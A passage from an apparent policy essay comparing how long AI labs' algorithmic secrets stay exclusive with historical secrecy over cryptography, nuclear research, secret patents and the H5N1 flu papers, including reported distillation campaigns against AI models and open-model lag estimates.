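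Publishing DES revealed little because its tables look like arbitrary numbers. Researchers reverse-engineered some of the design rules, but they couldn't tell from a rule which attack it prevented. The defence also made the attack hard to discover by studying DES, since anyone who tried an early version on the full cipher would have got discouraging results. Biham and Shamir developed their first version against FEAL, a weaker Japanese cipher. Once FEAL was available, others made progress too. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against it in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, slightly before Biham and Shamir.

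During their long silence, the designers couldn't answer the many people who suspected that IBM or the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES, because doing so would have revealed the attack.

An AI lab's training setting that prevents a failure would resemble the DES tables, because outsiders would see only that nothing went wrong. But both cryptographic secrets come from a small field in the 1970s, so how long they lasted is a poor guide to how long an AI insight will stay exclusive. We also can't count the secrets that nobody has rediscovered or released.

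### How far competitors trail in AI

Nobody has published comparable dates for many AI insights, so researchers instead measure how far one group's models trail another's. They usually compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

Epoch AI compares open models with leading models using a combined score from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model wasn't significantly better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers both short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation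 (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open models took to match the models that began each era of AI. The newest estimate, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General benchmarks, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general benchmarks | About 8 months |
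| Cloutier and colleagues | Tasks for AI agents | 4.8 to 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking skills, models up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the test, and also on the definition of catching up. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind on CAISI's benchmarks but matched a model only 5 months older on AISI's short hacking tasks. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rises from 4 months to 6 if catching up means that the open model's estimated score exceeds the older closed model's, rather than being close enough that the difference might be chance.

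Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones. Some of that difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly during private benchmarks.

It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months is down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's figure of 4 months is slightly up from an average of 3 between January 2023 and October 2025. Cloutier and colleagues say the time to catch up halves with each era, but their figures show a smaller drop in the latest era, from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and 6.

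AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Why a gap isn't the lifetime of a secret

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders had the performance their followers have now. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. A lab that wants to know how long its newest insight will stay exclusive needs a forecast of the forward-looking gap, which is the time competitors will take to reach today's best performance.

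A competitor can also catch up without learning the secret, by finding a different method that works as well or by buying more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes these options for labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, along with copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' answers. It credits DeepSeek with useful methods of its own but predicts that the richer labs will find more.

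A competitor that knows every secret may also trail for lack of chips. By the lead-time formula, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lab with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute is ln(10)/ln(15) = 0.85 years behind, or about 10 months. That is longer than any gap in the table, so on these assumptions compute alone could explain every gap. If training on answers from another company's model cut the compute needed by a factor of three, the lab's gap would fall to about 5 months.

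Even a lab that learns a method on the day of a rival's release needs time to use it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a new training run that might take three months, while the leaders move further ahead. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If the rumour is true, the months between o1 and competing products greatly overstate how long the method stayed exclusive.

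Measuring from a model's release can also understate how long an insight stayed exclusive. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it, so the model's methods were at least seven months old when competitors first saw the results.

In biology, outsiders came close to matching a lab's system with only partial information about it. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, beat its competitors by a wide margin in a 2020 contest. A small academic team knew the system's general design but not its exact architecture or training methods. Within seven months, the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 percent on one measure from the contest, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. We can't tell from the scores how many of DeepMind's unpublished methods the team had found.

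### Copying through a model's answers

Distillation makes the connection between performance and secrecy even less clear. Labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also train on the answers of a rival's model without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and much larger claims followed in 2026.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, Fast Company Middle East reported Google's complaint that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it worked.

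In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, and said the Chinese government probably knew. By October, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. That is over nine times February's total for three labs, although some of the increase may reflect better detection.

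These counts come from companies that compete with the labs they accuse, and outsiders can't check who was behind an account without the underlying records. The agencies' support makes the claims more credible, but the agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' data.

The evidence is weaker for the later claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on OpenAI's newest model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that these reports rested largely on anonymous sources, with no published server logs, account records or training data. Similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other. OpenAI had separately linked part of a campaign involving more than 15,000 users to people connected with Moonshot, but Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

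More independent evidence comes from a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the documents show companies and universities using American models' answers to train Chinese ones. This establishes that the practice is common in China, but not that a particular lab used fraudulent accounts. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though it can break a supplier's terms of use. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

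The amount of data allegedly collected would be large enough to matter. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 per exchange. It guesses that distillation can save a lab several times the compute, but calls the evidence patchy.

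A lab can gain these skills by imitating another model without learning how that model acquired them. For example, its new model might solve equations in Claude's style even though its engineers don't know how Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic would then lose some of its lead, but its methods would remain secret. The lab would still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning across many kinds of task, and it would struggle to overtake the original model through imitation.

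Reasoning traces, the intermediate work a model writes before its answer, make the model easier to imitate. A student model trained only on the final answers to hard problems learns little about how to solve new ones. A full trace shows which steps the original model tried and how it corrected its mistakes. Labs that hide traces are therefore mainly protecting the model's skill, although an expert might also infer something about its training from how it reasons.

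Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. According to the anonymous sources, the Chinese labs responded by turning to OpenAI's models, which were easier to probe. If that is right, the safeguards protected Claude but did less to slow Anthropic's competitors, because they needed only one leading model they could still copy.

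## Comparison with state secrecy over nuclear research and inventions

A lab can't stop an outsider who rediscovers one of its secrets from publishing it. Nuclear physicists had the same problem in 1939, when a few of them tried to keep discoveries about uranium secret by private agreement. In 1946 Congress passed a law on nuclear secrets that applied to everyone.

### Szilard's failed pact

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each atom hit by a neutron releases more neutrons, which hit more atoms. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), the response was cool. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions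 Szilard was then considering. Because he had patented the idea, they also suspected that he wanted money, although he had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, Columbia University's leading nuclear physicist, to keep work on this secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down a danger he considered unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume it was real and prepare for it.

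On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that bombs might be possible and said he would cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own experiments but not secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea. In March they published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

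Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly asked a journal to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

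Joliot's group had several reasons to refuse. The plan seemed to come from two refugees with little influence, and anyone who broke it would get the credit and the research money. The French also doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany. Finally, an American news agency had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had announced their result first, so the secret already seemed to be out.

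Joliot cabled that he would publish, and on 22 April his group's paper estimated that each split atom releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

### Breit's committee

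After war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the government to act, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had no reputation to rely on.

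The most consequential secret was probably a measurement from spring 1940, when Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the number, but Columbia's George Pegram eventually persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and abandoned it for heavy water, which they never had enough of.

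Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some historians give the German error less weight, because another German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, but the army still preferred heavy water.

In June 1940 an American journal published the discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium. Its discoverers hadn't noticed the connection with fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was organising a committee to prevent such mistakes. Smyth dates Breit's proposal for the committee to April, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June.

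Journal editors agreed to send Breit any paper on fission. Committee members reviewed the papers by post, released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement. In the Soviet Union, Flyorov noticed the resulting absence of papers.

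Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked a year earlier. France was collapsing, which made the danger much easier to believe, and he had a position at the National Research Council. He also needed only the journals' cooperation, because nearly every important American physics paper passed through a few editors. AI researchers can post papers online without an editor, so a similar committee today would need every lab's cooperation.

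### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the Act was the first American statute to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. It called the protected information "Restricted Data".

The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) gives the later definition of Restricted Data, which covers "all data" on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data. On the government's reading, a weapon design that a physicist works out at home is secret even if no official has seen it. Lawyers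 call such information "born secret".

Ordinary classification doesn't reach this far. The table compares nuclear secrecy with a lab's own policy.

| Task | AI lab | Nuclear secrecy law |
|---|---|---|
| Choose who may know | Managers keep lists for each project | The government investigates people and grants clearances |
| Decide what is secret | Staff label projects or review papers | Officials write classification guides, which list topics and how secret each one is |
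| Punish leaks | The lab dismisses or sues people, and prosecutors can charge thieves | Courts can imprison people who disclose the data, for life if they meant to harm the United States |
| Release information | The lab decides whether and when | Officials must keep reviewing the data and declassify what is safe to publish |
| Control outsiders with the same idea | The lab can't | The same law applies to them |

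A classification guide saves reviewers from having to judge every fact from scratch. It would also help a thief, as a lab's list of sensitive words would, so the government classifies many of its guides. The government's duty to release information is easy to overlook. Conjecture's policy, by comparison, does not require anyone to ask whether the reason for secrecy still applies.

### A published boundary

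Scientists leaving the Manhattan Project needed to know what they could say. In August 1945, a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army released an official history of the project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Scientists could discuss anything in the Smyth Report, as it became known, but according to its foreword, they faced severe penalties for disclosing more without permission.

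The Army's rules for choosing the contents allowed officials to release a useful fact if 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory, or 180 researcher-months of work. The training method in the earlier example would have passed this test, since a competitor who knew that one of the 40 approaches worked could expect to find it in 41 researcher-months.

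A lab could use a similar test to decide which insights to protect, and publish a similar boundary for its staff. But it would have to get the boundary right the first time. The first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned that fission products can poison a reactor, and a later edition left this out. The Soviet translation included the missing passage, so someone had evidently compared the two editions. The deletion had only shown that the fact was important.

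### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the law against people who had never worked for it. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. Morland wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

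On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication, and later that month he issued a preliminary injunction. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* reports his reasoning that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling for it could help cause a nuclear war. MTSU's encyclopedia of free-speech law calls the case one of the few in which an American court has issued an injunction against publishing a story.

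Expert witnesses disagreed about how much the article would help another country. In affidavits collected in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one expert argued that it would save readers substantial time and resources. Another found nothing in it that a scientist couldn't work out from well-known physics. Both could be right, because an idea can follow from public knowledge and still take a long time to find.

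The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who had reached similar conclusions, and the government dropped the case. The Progressive then published the article as Morland had written it, including some technical errors. No higher court decided whether the government can treat a private citizen's own thoughts as born secret.

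The lawsuit revealed information. Many amateurs had theories about the hydrogen bomb, and readers couldn't tell which to believe until the government went to court over one of them. EBSCO's summary says experts on both sides agreed that Morland's information was accurate. The magazine claimed that the attempt to suppress the article disclosed far more than the article did. It had an interest in saying so, but the government had certainly made the subject famous.

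The case suggests that a law can delay publication of an idea outsiders can reconstruct, but probably not for long. Losing control of the idea also did less damage than Warren feared. A country that understands the principle of a hydrogen bomb still needs nuclear material and years of engineering. Using an AI insight likewise takes chips and engineers, but several companies already have both.

### Secret patents

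A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the invention. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the American government can order the Patent Office to withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to reveal the invention if it thinks publication would harm national security. Each order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The government imposed 356 that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new ones. *Your patent sucks*, the transcript of a video about patents, gives a more recent but less reliable count of 6,543.

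Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support. Orders on private inventors, known as "John Doe" orders, are rarer and legally more doubtful, since they restrict a citizen's speech before it happens. There were none in fiscal 2024 and, according to the transcript, 18 in 2025. In 2018, the Federation of American Scientists asked whether inventors had patented any of the inventions released from secrecy that year, and the Patent Office had no record of any such patents.

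A secrecy order can also come after the research is already public. In 1986 Amos Fiat, Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir, all at the Weizmann Institute, applied for an American patent on a zero-knowledge method of proving one's identity. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office ordered them to keep it secret and to warn Americans who had heard about it that passing it on could lead to prison. The three had already presented the work at conferences in several countries. They weren't American citizens and had done the research in Israel. The office withdrew the order within days, after the news spread among researchers and journalists.

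The Act gives the government little control over AI labs. The Patent Office learns about an invention when somebody applies for a patent, and a lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret never applies.

### What wartime secrecy did to later invention

The best evidence on the harm from such orders comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office imposed about 11,200 of them. It lifted nearly all of those still in force on 30 November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found records of 8,475 of the affected applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He also identified 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not restrict. He excluded Manhattan Project patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945.

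Simply comparing secret patents with others would be misleading. Officials chose important inventions, and later patents cited these about one and a half times as often as typical ones. Gross instead used the fact that the orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 usually stayed secret for years longer than one from 1945. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, then measured how the gap changed:

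effect of shorter secrecy = (secret 1945 − other 1945) − (secret 1940 − other 1940)

In an invented example, later inventors cite 50 percent of the secret patents from 1940 and 54 percent of comparable public ones, a difference of −4 percentage points. For 1945, the figures are 60 and 54 percent, a difference of 6 points. The effect is 6 − (−4), or 10 percentage points. In the real data, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940, among patents whose owners had no wartime research contract.

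Patents that officials considered but didn't make secret showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The gap appeared mainly in citations from inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. Gross concludes that the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions because of secrecy, but that inventors didn't permanently forget the ideas. He detected no effect for government research contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers.

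Firms with a high share of secret patents also became more likely to stop patenting in the affected technologies, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms without government contracts. The chemical company Du Pont listed almost no products named in secret patents in its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

Secrecy did keep the inventions out of print. According to Gross's summary of the study, new words from the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", became more common in books and in the text of other patents only after 1945. But word counts in publications don't measure what spies had learned. The Soviet Union obtained detailed bomb designs during the war, partly from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British security had cleared.

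The study has other weaknesses. Patents didn't list citations until 1947, and examiners probably added most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions are similar but not that one inventor learned from the other. Gross also can't tell whether firms invented less or merely patented less. And a wartime order could stop a firm from selling its own invention, whereas an AI lab keeps using the insight it withholds. The loss of follow-on invention is therefore more relevant to AI, because competitors can't build on a method they haven't seen, whether a government or a lab hid it.

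In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions that mattered to the economy. Companies and lawyers objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and push research out of the patent system.

### The case for locking down AI labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants secrecy much closer to that of the Manhattan Project. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that AGI will decide military competition between the United States and China, and that American labs protect AGI secrets no better than an ordinary start-up would. He thinks algorithmic secrets could be as valuable as having 10 to 100 times as much compute, which is a lead of two to four years if progress is about threefold a year, as he assumes.

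He believes that labs can defend these secrets because only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. But he doubts that private companies can defend them alone against a major government. Companies can't investigate employees as thoroughly as a state can, and they can't threaten to imprison them for leaks. He cites a security expert's estimate, which covers model weights but not research insights. The expert thought that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme, and that only a government project could reduce the chance below 10 percent.

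His list of measures, which includes isolated data centres, shielded offices and security clearances, resembles RAND's highest security level. He uses Fermi's carbon measurement to show what withholding one number can achieve. He calls the German mistake decisive, a stronger claim than Weart makes.

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within two years. Chinese labs did produce reasoning models soon after OpenAI, but OpenAI had itself announced the approach, so shielded offices couldn't have kept it secret.

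People who favour such conditions argue that researchers would accept them, since military engineers already do. Israeli army developers, for example, write software on networks with no internet connection and mostly keep quiet about it because they understand why it matters. A lab that started now could solve the practical problems gradually. It might let people work from home at first, then try a second secure office near where they live. If it waited for an emergency, its security staff would ban home working.

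The comparison with soldiers is limited because a soldier who reveals secrets can go to prison, and no foreign army openly offers to triple his salary. We also cannot know how many secrets such networks lose without anyone noticing.

### Objections

Security slows research, but Aschenbrenner argues that keeping 90 percent of the speed is better than having everything stolen. A lab that slows by 10 percent loses about 1.2 months of progress a year relative to a rival working at full speed. If effective compute triples each year (g = 3), an insight that doubles it is worth 7.6 months of progress, so preventing one such leak a year would justify a slowdown of up to 63 percent. If the rival would have found the insight within three months anyway, the limit falls to 25 percent.

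The 10 percent is only his illustration, and the actual figure may be rising. AI researchers increasingly depend on AI tools, many of which come from outside companies and wouldn't work on an isolated network without special arrangements. A leading lab could install its own models there, but it would have to replace other companies' tools or negotiate to use them on that network.

Requiring clearances would also exclude many AI researchers, because the American government normally grants clearances only to citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. That count covers people who published conference papers, not the staff of the leading labs, but it suggests how many researchers a citizens-only rule could exclude. The nuclear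 precedent also gives little support for such a rule. Szilard, Fermi and Weisskopf were all immigrants, and Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first reactor in 1942.

Another objection is that classification would concentrate power. A few officials and executives would know what the most capable systems could do, while outside evaluators would need the government's permission to examine them. An employee who warned the public about a dangerous model could face prison instead of a lawsuit. Even without new laws, strict protection of algorithms can give a company an excuse to be less open about risks. A lab could in principle keep its training methods secret and still publish its safety findings, but outsiders would have to trust it to separate the two.

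American policy has long tried to keep basic science open. Under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification when national security requires control. University research on AI would usually count as fundamental. Much of the work inside AI labs wouldn't, because the directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A lab that withholds its methods to protect its business therefore gives up one of the better arguments against government control of those methods.

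Congress would also have to define what to restrict. The Atomic Energy Act covers weapons and a few materials that people rarely handle by accident. A law covering "all data" on training AI models would include university courses and thousands of published papers, while a narrower law would have to describe the methods Congress wanted to hide.

The American government's actions in autumn 2026 avoided this problem. The government sanctioned companies tied to Linwei Ding and accused Chinese labs of distillation. These measures target people who take information from American labs and don't restrict what those labs may publish about their own research.

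## Comparison with cryptography, biology and quantitative finance

American law can forbid a physicist to publish a weapon design, but it gives officials much less power over research on cryptography and biological viruses, and nobody classifies a private company's trading strategies. People in cryptography, biology and finance have tried to protect dangerous or valuable ideas by asking authors to hold back, giving details only to vetted readers, and paying staff to keep quiet.

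### How the NSA came to review academic papers

By 1977 academics had published encryption methods that GCHQ had been keeping secret. An internal NSA history, declassified in 2009, shows that the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although they had devised it without seeing any secret material. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, writes that the agency feared foreign governments might adopt codes it couldn't break, notice that their existing codes were weak, or learn how to attack American ones. Some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, so the United States couldn't quickly replace a code that a paper had undermined.

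In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers at its next symposium on cryptography might break arms-export law. He worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The agency disowned the letter, and the symposium went ahead. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university would pay to defend a professor in court but might not do so for a student. The student's adviser presented the paper instead.

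In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret, with a penalty of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Davida and the university's chancellor protested publicly, and the office lifted the order in June 1978.

The NSA's other legal tool, the arms-export rules, was also doubtful. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised that it was unconstitutional to use them to stop private scientists from publishing ideas about cryptography. The advice wasn't binding, so a researcher still couldn't be sure of avoiding prosecution. In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said he would ask Congress for a new law unless somebody found another solution.

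### The voluntary scheme of 1981

At Inman's request, an association of universities set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they couldn't tell how much secrecy the country needed without security clearances, which none of them had requested.

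In 1981 the group recommended a two-year trial of voluntary review. An author would send a paper to the NSA when submitting it to a journal. The agency would promptly suggest any cuts or delays and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even if the panel sided with the NSA, the author could still publish.

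Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that reviewers couldn't reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that the NSA would use a voluntary scheme to argue for a compulsory one. This fear was reasonable, because the agency had already shown the group a proposal that would make it a crime to publish some cryptography without a licence.

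By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. He estimates that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year. At that rate, if the reviews had been running for 18 months, authors had submitted at least 31 percent of their papers.

Pierce nevertheless declared the scheme a failure in 1984, quoting a journalist who said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Both accounts could be right, because the NSA worried less about the average paper than about a single "blockbuster" containing a radical breakthrough, which a scheme that missed two thirds of papers could easily miss. The agency also disliked reviewing papers while journals were already circulating them.

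The NSA's review scheme continued beyond its first two years. ACM (1994), a report for a society of computer scientists, found it still running more than a decade later. Some authors had agreed not to publish and others had made minor changes, but the NSA had asked for little and researchers had become less afraid of it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also describes the review as still in effect, with no apparent long-term harm to research, though it relies on ACM for this. Neither report could measure how many students had chosen another subject to avoid trouble.

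The scheme probably lasted because it required so little, which also made it easy to defeat. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast encryption in software. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported Xerox's account that the NSA had asked the company not to publish it. One of Merkle's colleagues, who had received the paper for comment, objected to the request and gave the paper to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Gilmore had broken no criminal law, and Xerox decided not to sue.

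The NSA said it had no record of reviewing Merkle's paper and that it approved about 93 percent of the papers it received. Xerox denied that pressure from the agency had influenced its decision. Merkle disagreed with Gilmore's action. The reviewer had made no promise to the NSA, much as del Ferro's family had made none to Tartaglia.

Withholding American papers also became less effective as other countries caught up. By March 1994, a trade association had found 152 foreign products that used DES. An American author who withheld an improvement could no longer assume that foreign engineers would have to do without one.

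### Two flu papers and a missing access system

Biologists faced a similar request in 2011, but the danger was easier to explain to the public. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each found mutations that let a form of the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

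That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the American government, reviewed Fouchier's manuscript, which *Science* was considering, and Kawaoka's, which *Nature* was considering. On 30 November the board asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations, according to a statement by the journal's editor in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. According to *NSABB Recommends Limiting Details In Publication Of Controversial H5N1 Research* (2011), the board was willing to let the journals publish the general conclusions, and its advice wasn't binding.

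A redacted paper would still have confirmed that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. In the earlier example of 40 approaches, such confirmation helps a competitor who has doubts more than a shorter list of candidates does. Fouchier had already described the result at a conference in September, so redaction could protect only the details.

Board members explained their reasons publicly in February 2012. The Hindu's *Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers* (2012) reports their fear that somebody could misuse the full papers. A flu pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a small increase in its probability would be serious, and the journals couldn't make the mutations secret again after printing them.

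Opponents of redaction argued that the details could also save lives, because laboratories that track bird flu could look for the same mutations in wild viruses and give early warning. *Nature*'s editor, quoted in CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, thought it essential for public health that the full details reach researchers. *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011) reproduces a broader argument by the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who thought that unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem often do the best experiments. Officials cannot put such people on an access list because nobody knows yet who they are.

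The two sides might have compromised by giving the methods only to scientists who needed them. The editor of *Science* said that his decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for doing this. Fouchier's team submitted a shortened version despite disagreeing with the board. But Fouchier estimated that about 1,000 experts in more than 100 organisations should have the details, and he doubted that information shared with more than ten people would stay secret.

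The earlier formula supports his doubt, since a secret known to 1,000 people will probably leak within a year even if each person has only a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it. The list would also have had to include laboratories that American officials couldn't supervise, in countries where the virus was circulating. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay, partly because nobody could set up a workable access system in time.

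On 30 March the board reversed its advice after reading revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's (NSABB, 2012). The majority no longer thought that the papers would immediately enable misuse, and it had new evidence that knowledge of specific mutations could improve surveillance. According to NIH, the American health research agency, the board also considered unpublished data on the disease and information about security threats.

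The reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong, because the board had different manuscripts and more information the second time. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had chosen speakers who favoured publication. The lack of an access system may also have influenced the vote, since members who still wanted to restrict the methods had no practical way to share them with flu laboratories.

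*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm. Such misuse would be so rare that its absence is weak evidence about whether the board's original fear was reasonable.

The board could only advise. The American government had more influence over the authors than over the journals, because NIH had helped pay for both studies. The Dutch government, by contrast, legally required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad, and he applied under protest.

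### Lending out dangerous protein designs

In 2025 a Microsoft team set up the kind of access system that the flu researchers had lacked. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order would produce a known toxin or part of a dangerous virus. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues studied whether AI could disguise such an order and published their results in *Science* that October.

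Wittmann's team used AI tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins. The work took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many would function. The screening programs missed many of the altered versions. The team told the software's developers privately, much as Kaminsky had told suppliers about the DNS flaw, and helped them improve it. The improved programs caught about 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

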